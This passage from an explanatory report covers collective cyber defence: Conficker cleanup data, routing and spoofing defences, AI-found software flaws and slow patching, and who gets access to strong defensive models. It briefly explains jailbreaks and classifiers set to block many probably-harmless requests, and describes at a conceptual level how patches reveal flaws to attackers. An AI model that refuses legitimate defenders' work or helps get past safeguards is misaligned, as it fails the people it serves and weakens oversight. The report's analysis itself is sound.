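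Defenders had some warning from a variant called B++, which appeared on 16 February, four days after the Working Group's announcement, and could take updates without contacting a listed name. Some members came to suspect that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to use up their time while the author relied on direct connections.

Blocking domain names still mattered for versions A and B, which lacked the direct connections and ran on far more machines. In late 2009 the defenders estimated that those versions were on 5 to 13 million machines, while version C appeared at only 300,000 to 400,000 internet addresses. Although each name worked for only one day, the names the defenders missed did lasting damage, because a machine that upgraded through one gained a direct connection that no registry could close.

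All but one of the people who spoke to the Rendon Group thought the Working Group had at least partly succeeded in keeping the author from using the botnet for a major attack. Nobody can check this, because the author's intentions never became clear.

### Six years of cleanup

Blocking domain names left the worm on infected computers, and the Working Group had no authority to remove it remotely. The group depended on the computers' owners and their internet providers to remove it. One member called this part of the work a "complete failure".

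Conficker was useful for research because its author abandoned it early. With nobody controlling the botnet, the number of infections depended mostly on how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers. Asghari and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, used this to test a popular policy, the national anti-botnet centre. These centres typically collect data on infected machines, pass it to internet providers, and help customers clean their computers. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had such centres or similar programmes, and Finland had run its own scheme since 2005.

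The researchers had sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs record internet addresses, and one machine can use many. A German customer typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months, so a weekly count would have exaggerated the German problem. The researchers therefore counted each country's active addresses in an average hour and divided by its number of broadband subscribers. They compared 62 countries after dropping India, where providers often put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the data had severe gaps.

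For each country they fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage. If the peak is H and comes at time T, the number of infected machines at a later time t is

H × e^(−γ(t − T))

The weekly rate of cleanup is γ. Its median was 0.009, which means infections fell by 37 per cent a year. They fell by about 23 per cent a year in countries at the slow end and by more than 50 per cent in those at the fast end. At the median rate, removing 99 per cent of infections takes almost ten years.

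Countries with national centres did not clean up significantly faster than the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.54). With so few national centres to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result counts against a large one.

The centres had concentrated on the right places, since in most of these countries most infections were on the networks of consumer internet providers. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes also said they had passed Conficker data to the providers, who may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had a controller. Two North American providers told the researchers they did notify customers, but some customers repeatedly ignored the messages and others soon caught the worm again.

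Peak infection levels varied much more between countries than cleanup speeds did. After the researchers allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, two national characteristics accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in peaks. Other things being equal, the peak was 5.5 times higher in countries with a lot of unlicensed software than in countries with little, and 2.2 times higher where information technology was less developed than where it was highly developed. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copy. These are only correlations, but they support the researchers' advice to install security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not.

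Cleanup speed was harder to explain, and correlated only weakly with how fast a country's users moved off Windows XP and Vista. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the use of those systems, so people with infected machines were apparently less likely than average to upgrade. Once a cleanup campaign has reached the attentive owners, the remaining ones will probably be harder to reach.

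### False routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and BGP has no way to check whether an announcement is true. A network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can draw in traffic meant for those addresses.

Route-origin validation catches the simplest false announcements. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed authorisation naming the network allowed to announce it. According to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), the regional registries that hand out internet addresses vouch for the holders, and each participating network runs software that collects and checks the authorisations. The network's routers then class every announcement as valid, invalid or unknown, and its operator decides whether to reject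 the invalid ones.

Suppose a hospital group authorises network A to announce its block of 65,536 addresses, but only as one piece. If network B announces the block, its announcement is invalid. If network A announces half the block separately, that announcement is invalid too, even though splitting a block can be a legitimate way to manage traffic. If the hospital group had published no authorisation, both announcements would be classed as unknown, so filtering out invalid routes wouldn't stop network B.

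Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), address holders have to publish signed authorisations, which protect them only to the extent that other networks use them to filter routes. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) explains that mistaken authorisations cause filtering networks to block legitimate routes. A provider that filters may then have to explain to its customers why they can't open a website that a rival's customers can. Much of the benefit of its filtering goes to address holders who aren't its customers.

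In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied where traffic goes when an invalid announcement is circulating. Between April and July 2026, they traced 169.5 million paths from 1,811 networks towards 2,764 blocks of addresses in IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Fewer than 10 per cent of the traces led only towards the invalid origin when a valid or unknown route was also available, compared with about a quarter when the invalid route was the only one.

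Those figures don't measure hijacking, because many invalid announcements come from mistakes or normal operations. On 30 June 2026, Tian and colleagues found 3,838 address blocks with invalid announcements. They didn't trace 2,562 of these, where the same network was also announcing a larger block that wasn't invalid. When there was no alternative route, invalid routes with an innocent explanation reached much more of the internet than unexplained ones. Some networks probably keep such routes to avoid cutting off legitimate destinations.

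A network that filters can still lose traffic to a hijacker, because routers prefer the most specific route to an address. Suppose network A rejects a false announcement for a small part of the hospital's block and keeps the true route for the whole block. If A's neighbour accepted the false announcement, it will send the traffic it receives from A for those addresses to the attacker. A's operator can't see this from A's routing tables, which show only the next network on the path.

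*RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to measure how many networks filter invalid routes. Some projects infer filtering from the routes that a network drops or passes on. Another, RoVista, gives each network a percentage score based on how many invalid routes it filters out. The same paper describes a rapid increase in the use of RPKI, while *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* calls progress slow. A network can publish authorisations without filtering, or filter without publishing them, so claims about "deployment" should specify which step they cover.

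The networks that do check authorisations mostly rely on the same software. *The Fault in Our Drafts* cites a measurement in which 72 per cent of users ran Routinator and 21 per cent ran the next most popular program. A serious flaw in Routinator could therefore disrupt checking on most of the participating networks at once.

### Members who still prefer the cheaper route

Route-origin validation checks only which network announces a block of addresses. An attacker can still lie about the path, for example by claiming a direct connection to the victim's network. Path validation would expose the lie, but under the main proposed standard, a path counts as secure only if every network along it takes part.

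Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, simulated this attack on a map of 39,056 networks, assuming that route-origin validation was already working everywhere. Even without path validation, at least 60 per cent of networks on average kept sending their traffic to the true destination, because the attacker's false path was one step longer than the real one and networks tend to prefer short paths.

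How much path validation could add depended on what members did with the information. A secure route may be longer or more expensive than an insecure one. The researchers drew on a survey of 100 network operators, 29 per cent of whom didn't say how they would rank security. They then calculated the best result that each policy could achieve, whichever networks took part:

| Where the operator ranks security | Operators who chose this | Highest average share of networks that avoid the attacker |
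|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% |
| Below both cost and path length | 41% | 75% |

Under the most popular policy, path validation could add at most 15 percentage points, even if every network adopted it. When half of all networks took part and ranked security above everything else, the gain was about 24 points.

The main problem is the downgrade attack. In one example from Lychev and colleagues, a web-hosting company pays the large network Level 3 as its provider and has a direct, secure route to it. The attacker's false route arrives through a network that exchanges traffic with the company for free. The company switches to the free route, although it has adopted path validation and its secure route still works.

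Recruiting the largest networks first barely helped. When the 13 largest and all their small customer networks took part, about 20 per cent of all networks, protection improved by less than 0.2 points unless networks put security first when choosing routes. Most networks reach the largest ones through providers they pay, so a false route often looks cheaper. Starting with 13 networks from the next tier down and their small customers improved protection by about one point.

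Partial adoption can harm networks that haven't adopted a defence. A Polish internet provider without path validation normally reached the music service Pandora in three steps, so it ignored an attacker's route that appeared to take five. When its own provider adopted path validation and switched to a longer secure route, the legitimate route grew to six steps, and the Polish company chose the attacker's. Adopters can prevent this kind of harm by ranking security last when they choose routes, but that policy also protects them least. Overall, networks without path validation gained from others' adoption more often than they lost.

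Anyone designing a shared defence should therefore ask what members will do when acting on its warnings would cost them money. The web-hosting company had installed the system, but it would have been wrong to count its network as covered for that reason.

### Forged sender addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a sender's address, but routers can deliver the packet without checking that address. In a reflection amplification attack, an attacker sends public servers small requests marked with the victim's address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

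*Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) explains that source-address validation can stop forged packets from leaving a network, through outbound checks, or from entering one, through inbound checks. Inbound checks protect the network that installs them, for instance against outsiders who pose as its own machines. A network that installs outbound checks pays to protect other networks, where the forged packets would have done their harm, and its own customers may never notice the difference.

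An attacker needs only one well-connected network that doesn't check outgoing traffic. Suppose the attacker can send 2 gigabits of forged requests a second from it, and each reply is 50 times as large as the request. The victim receives 100 gigabits a second whether 50 per cent or 99 per cent of other networks check. Wider coverage limits the attack only when the networks that still don't check have too little capacity, or when the attacker has trouble getting machines inside them.

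Researchers can detect outbound checks fairly well, according to *Grey Rhino Warning*, but inbound checks remain hard to measure from outside. The Spoofer project, run by the internet measurement group CAIDA, relies on volunteers to run tests from inside their own networks. Networks whose operators take no interest in the problem may well have no volunteers.

*Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 measurements of internet traffic for packets whose sender addresses come from reserved ranges, such as those for private networks, which shouldn't appear on the public internet. It found a clear upward trend in the number of networks passing on such packets. This is partly because more networks use private addresses internally now that the older address system has run out of space, but filtering at the points where networks meet would have stopped the packets. The result doesn't measure how many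 networks filter forged addresses, because a network that lets private addresses through might still catch other forgeries.

### How to spot partial coverage

Displacement is easy to miss because members' own figures improve. Suppose attacks on members fall from 100 a month to 30, while attacks on non-members rise from 20 to 80. Members see a fall of 70 per cent, but the total has dropped only from 120 to 110. Those running a shared defence therefore have to measure attacks on non-members as well. Defenders' attention can also shift from one threat to another. One person the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Zeus botnet had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

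Participation figures don't show whether an attacker has bypassed a defence. Version E of Conficker could spread without any registry leaving the effort to block the worm's domain names, so the number of blocked names was the wrong measure. Defenders would have learned more by checking whether infected machines were receiving new code by any route.

The number of infected machines can keep falling slowly even if a new clean-up campaign has no effect, so a better test is whether the yearly percentage fall increases after the campaign begins. If it doesn't, the campaign probably isn't reaching the remaining owners. Their machines are worth cleaning even when the original infection has become harmless, because they may also be infected with something else. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker logs with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 per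 cent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6 per cent, which they still considered high.

Measuring equipment can create false confidence. In late 2010, recorded Conficker infections in China dropped sharply. The researchers found clues that Chinese users had moved to IPv6 addresses, which the sinkhole couldn't observe directly. Sinkhole server failures caused other sudden drops. Anyone reporting a falling count as a success should first check that the equipment can still detect the machines it counted before.

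## Getting repairs to every operator after AI finds the flaws

A machine remains vulnerable to a flaw until its owner installs the repair. A shared defence that funds only the search for flaws will therefore leave its slowest members with many known flaws unrepaired.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it, now listed as CVE-2026-5194. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also wrote an attack that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a criminal could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers had fixed the flaw by late May.

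After a flaw is found, one of six outside security firms normally reproduces it, judges how serious it is, and writes a report, which goes privately to the maintainers. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average.

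When the maintainers of a library like wolfSSL release a fix, it is only about halfway to the operators who need it. Suppose a manufacturer builds wolfSSL into the gateways that connect a water utility's pumps to its control room. The manufacturer has to notice the new version, put it into its own software, test the result and publish an update. The utility has to learn that its gateways contain wolfSSL and find a time to install the update. The last gateway to get the fix may be at a remote pumping station that an engineer visits once a year.

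AI speeds up some steps in this chain more than others. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and many also use the model to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a commercial tool that drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw, which a person then approves. Customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than open-source repair largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Much of the delay therefore comes from handing work from one organisation to another, which a better model doesn't fix.

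### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

By late May 2026, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic gave no total for the partners' repairs, so outsiders can't work out what share of the 10,000 flaws has been fixed. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company asks the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since they would help attackers find unpatched machines, but that reason doesn't apply to a count of repairs.

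The figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scans separately, are much better. This table combines its May update, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which quotes the dashboard at that time, and the November dashboard from Anthropic (2026):

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
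| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. Only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through those firms. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. It sent 3,225 more reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every possible flaw.

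By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or 12 per cent, up from 6 per cent in May. Anthropic said in May that the figure was low partly because the 90-day window had only just opened for most reports. That explanation is weaker now, because the window for every flaw reported by 22 May closed in August and the number of patches is still well under half of the 1,596 reports in May alone. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

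Between the two dates, maintainers released about three patches a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21 a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take nearly four years even if no more arrived. Some are false alarms, but a maintainer has to read them to find that out.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found 5,276 valid, unique entries in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Those 217 fixes cover about 0.6 per cent of all the possible flaws. Garrity says that fixes have stalled, since the ledger gained only 15 between September and November. But the dashboard's total of fixes rose from the 421 that VulnCheck quoted in September to 629. The two counts may differ partly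 because the ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes. Repair is slow by either count, but the claim that it has stalled is true only of the ledger.

Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 by early November, and 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 94 per cent figure is consistent with his results, because it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

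### How a repair exposes those who wait

Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Suppose a program copies a name from an incoming message into a space meant for 64 characters and never checks the length. The repair adds a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the old code with the new sees the added line and knows to try a longer name on a machine that lacks it. The extra characters will spill into the neighbouring memory and may let the sender take control.

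With open-source software, a fix is public as soon as the maintainers add it to the shared code, which can be before the official release. With commercial software, an attacker has to compare the compiled programs from before and after the fix, which used to take an expert. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could do some of this work. Their system produced working attacks on five Microsoft programs from the patches alone. They warned that when a vendor releases updates in stages, whoever receives a patch first can attack those still waiting for it.

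Language models have made building attacks easier and more widely applicable. Hackers can now use AI to build an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The same article cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches came out, on average, seven days after attacks on the flaw had begun. That average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, and it combines two situations. A patch can only help if attackers are already using the flaw, but if nobody knew about it, attackers can learn of it from the patch and try to exploit it before everyone has installed the fix.

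Keeping repairs secret wouldn't avoid the race for long. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws. Attackers with similar models will find some too.

### The median and the slowest tenth

The patch gap varies widely between operators, and the usual summary figures hide the operators in most danger. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same remote-access program and its maker releases a patch. Six hundred utilities install it after 7 days, 300 after 30 days and the last 100 after 300 days. The median patch gap is 7 days and the average is about 43 days, both far below the 300 days that the slowest 100 utilities go unpatched.

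A utility is exposed from the day attackers have a working attack until the day it installs the patch. Adding up those days for all the utilities gives the total exposure:

| Attack ready after | Utilities exposed that day | Total exposure, in utility-days | Share borne by the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 400 | 27,800 | 98% |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 42,200 | 71% |

When attackers took four weeks to exploit a flaw after its patch was released, as with the Conficker worm, the majority of operators, who patched within a week, were safe. If attackers need only one day, every operator is exposed for a while, and total exposure rises by half. The slowest tenth of operators to patch still account for most of that exposure.

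If there is money for only one improvement, halving the patch gap of the slowest 100 utilities would cut total exposure by 36 per cent, though the median would stay at 7 days. Halving the gap of the 600 fastest would halve the median but cut exposure by only 5 per cent. The case for starting with the slowest is stronger if a breach at any one utility gives access to a system they all share. Anyone judging a proposal should ask for the patch gap of the slowest tenth as well as the median.

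Slow operators also fall further behind as AI finds more flaws. The average number of published, unrepaired flaws on a machine equals the rate of new patches multiplied by the patch gap. If a serious patch comes out every 100 days, a utility that takes 300 days to install each one has three unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate to one every 25 days and the utility doesn't speed up, it has twelve. Although these flaws existed before anyone found them, attackers now have a description of each.

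### Why infrastructure operators patch late

Large firms are slow to patch too. A Red Hat executive estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. According to Security Magazine, a firm first has to find the affected machines, work out what the patch might disturb, test it, get approval for the change, schedule an outage and, in many cases, satisfy a regulator.

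For operational technology, the longest delay in patching is often the wait for a planned shutdown, because restarting a controller may mean stopping the plant. If a power station shuts down for maintenance once a year, a patch released on a random date will wait six months on average, even if staff install patches at every shutdown. They may also be right to wait, because a faulty patch on a pump controller can interrupt the water supply.

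Certification adds to the delay in hospitals. A scanner or an infusion pump is a medical device, and its manufacturer has to show that it still works safely after a change. A hospital that installs an operating-system patch without approval may lose the manufacturer's support, so it waits for an approved version. Old equipment is a bigger problem because there may never be a patch. Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, longer than their makers support the software and sometimes longer than the makers stay in business. Without a patch, the operator can only replace the machine or restrict what can connect to it.

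Small operators have very few people to handle all of this. A rural water company may have one technician who looks after the computers along with everything else. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that critical infrastructure providers in particular find patching "really, really difficult". She considers it an open question how much Glasswing will benefit organisations with few resources.

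In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone (2025) call such organisations "trailing-edge", meaning that they depend on old software, understaff their security and install patches late. Murphy and Stone argue that this can look like a sensible way to save money as long as attackers don't think a small firm is worth the effort of attacking.

Cheaper attacks, in their view, undermine that calculation. Suppose an attack on a small utility has a 2 per cent chance of producing a $20,000 ransom. It is worth $400 to the attacker, who won't spend $5,000 of skilled labour on it. At $168, the cost of the median successful run in AISI's Zero Energy test, the attack pays. (A real utility would differ from the test network in many ways, so the figure indicates only the rough scale.)

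Murphy and Stone also argue that because AI lets attackers develop and launch attacks earlier, a lagging firm that catches up with today's best defenders will still be too slow. It needs faster repair than anyone manages now, or software that can withstand an attack while it waits for a patch. This was a forecast, and they had no measurements of attacks on small firms to test it with. Events since then mostly fit it. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in autumn 2026 used already known flaws, and trailing-edge organisations have the most of those.

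### Paying the people who write the patches

Many open-source projects that infrastructure relies on have a handful of unpaid maintainers, and some have none. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers sort and fix flaws found by AI, according to the Atlantic Council. Divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, the grants would come to about $18,000 each.

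Commercial efforts are larger. In May IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, which they describe as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. The security company Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to maintain projects that nobody else looks after. A company that repairs everyone's software also has a say in whose flaws get fixed first. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, welcomes the pooling of this work but argues that how such an effort is governed matters as much as whether it exists.

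Money can help a lot at this stage, because one good patch works for every user of the software. But money spent here doesn't help the technician at the water company, who will receive more patches than before.

### The American clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency, the cyber security agency CISA and the National Cyber Director to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop people from scanning for the same flaws twice, check the findings, decide which flaws to fix first, and coordinate how patches are distributed. Companies take part voluntarily.

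The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July. Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported that the White House would not say which companies had joined. In August CISA launched Gold Eagle's software, which takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), reports that pass go to VINCE, the existing platform for coordinating private disclosure.

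Removing duplicates before they reach a maintainer would help, since Garrity counted 1,654 in Anthropic's ledger alone. But the people running the platform may not be able to keep up. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University doesn't have funding for enough analysts. Reports could then wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse money for the 2027 fiscal year.

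Voluntary membership is less of a problem here than it would be in a takedown. Researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning what they like and reporting to maintainers directly, which wastes some effort but doesn't undo what members achieve. A more serious worry is that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target. An intruder who broke into it would get information that would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies.

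Gold Eagle might do the most good late in the process, when operators are installing patches. The government knows which flaws foreign agencies and criminal gangs are using, so it can tell operators which patch to install first and what to do about a control system that can't be patched. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, considers this a really important role for government. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, replies that Congress gave the job to CISA, and that the administration should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with operators. Both could be right, since advice reaches utilities best through people they already know.

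### Duties on manufacturers

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products containing software to fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. In most cases they must provide the security updates free. A manufacturer that discovers a flaw in a component such as wolfSSL must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice.

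Clearinghouses and grants do little about gateway makers that never adopt the new version of a library. European law addresses this problem by requiring updates. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so utilities elsewhere may benefit from the same updates.

The slowest tenth of operators will benefit late from the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Its repair duties don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so an unmodified controller installed in 2015 isn't covered. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own EU legislation. The Act generally expects automatic security updates by default, but its recitals make an exception for industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. The manufacturer's duties also don't require operators to install updates.

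### Help for the operators themselves

Executive Order 14409 also directs CISA to make security tools and services, including the most capable AI models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of 27 August, urges governments to fund cyber defence, beginning with essential services that lack staff or budget, as DW reports. It also calls on leading AI companies to give infrastructure defenders access to models, financial support and training, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OODA Loop counts 116 signatories, including Anthropic and Microsoft.

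The request for money and training is more useful to small operators than the request for access. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) say the hard part is turning AI capabilities into operational readiness, which takes trained people and sound basic security. The technician at the water company can use a model to find out which gateways contain wolfSSL, but she still needs a second pump to run while the first one restarts.

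Utilities that are short of staff can share some of the work. Suppose 40 small utilities run the same controller, and testing a patch on it takes three working days. If each utility runs its own tests, they will spend 120 days in total, and many will put it off. A joint team with its own test controller could test the patch once and then spend half a day installing it at each site, for a total of 23 days. The saving shrinks where every plant has its own custom setup, and each utility still has to agree to an outage for the installation.

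## Deciding who may use the strongest defensive models

The same model can find flaws in a water utility's gateways for the utility's technician or for a gang that wants a ransom. Restricting the model keeps it from attackers, but also shuts out most of the operators it could protect.

How much operators lose without access to the strongest defensive models depends on what software they need to protect. A few capable teams can search for flaws in software that everybody uses, so a hospital in Lagos gets a safer browser without having the model. But nobody else examines the software that an operator wrote or configured for itself, so that operator needs either the model or somebody with access to run it for them.

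### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a model than everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski want the governments that host AI developers to encourage it, so that response teams and infrastructure operators in allied countries keep their access even when the public loses it. A developer has three basic options:

| Option | Who gets the model | When it fits | Main cost |
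|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Anyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | The model adds little to what attackers already have | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Defenders who pass identity checks, each with only the functions they need | Misuse could do serious harm, but many defenders can handle the model safely | Checks and monitoring are expensive and put some defenders off |
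| Deny by default | A few closely vetted organisations | Misuse could give an attacker abilities close to a state's | Most defenders get nothing directly |

The right option can differ between defenders. A large cloud provider can guard its account well and protects thousands of customers, so giving it access is an easy decision even when the model is dangerous. A rural hospital matters just as much to its patients, but it may be unable to stop an intruder from taking over its account.

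The hospital can still benefit if a vetted team runs the model for it. With the hospital's permission, the team attacks its network as a skilled intruder would, then gives it a list of things to fix. The hospital never holds a login to the model, so nobody can steal one from it. But it has to trust the team with a list of its weaknesses, and the team can only visit a limited number of hospitals.

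Vetting also protects less as membership grows. If each member has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of somebody stealing and misusing its access, the chance of at least one such theft in a year is about 5 per cent with 50 members and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. At that scale somebody will misuse them, so a developer also has to limit what each account can do and quickly cut off any that are stolen.

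### Who got into Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Many of the new members maintain code that others rely on, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

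Choosing members by the number of people at risk makes sense for finding flaws in shared software. But a utility that serves 50,000 people will never qualify by that measure, so it has to depend on its suppliers qualifying.

The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, was not in the first group. CPO Magazine describes weeks of concern that Europe was falling behind in its preparations. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the European Commission access to a new model.

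Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get it. The Commission could not confirm until September that ENISA was testing the model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which new American export controls made harder. ENISA may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. An unnamed source said that Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original.

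In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, so a three-month wait used up between a quarter and a half of ENISA's head start. Anyone counting the members of such a programme should count only those who can log in, and check which version they get.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

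Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. This gives some protection against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, because a trick that works only slightly will unlock only harmless answers. But Fable 5 may also refuse a hospital technician's honest question about a flaw, while Mythos 5 would answer the same question from a Glasswing partner.

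OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In September 2026 it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. ENISA is also testing Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Astra was running without safeguards when it solved the Zero Energy range, so that result is a better guide to the capabilities the small group has than to those available to paying customers.

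### The June 2026 export directive

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government intervened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide. |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. |
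| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 is back only for approved American organisations. |

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off its American customers too.

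The exemptions of 26 June also covered foreign staff at Anthropic and at the trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could therefore use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter didn't mention Fable 5, so the public had to wait a few more days for that model. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the wider relaxation.

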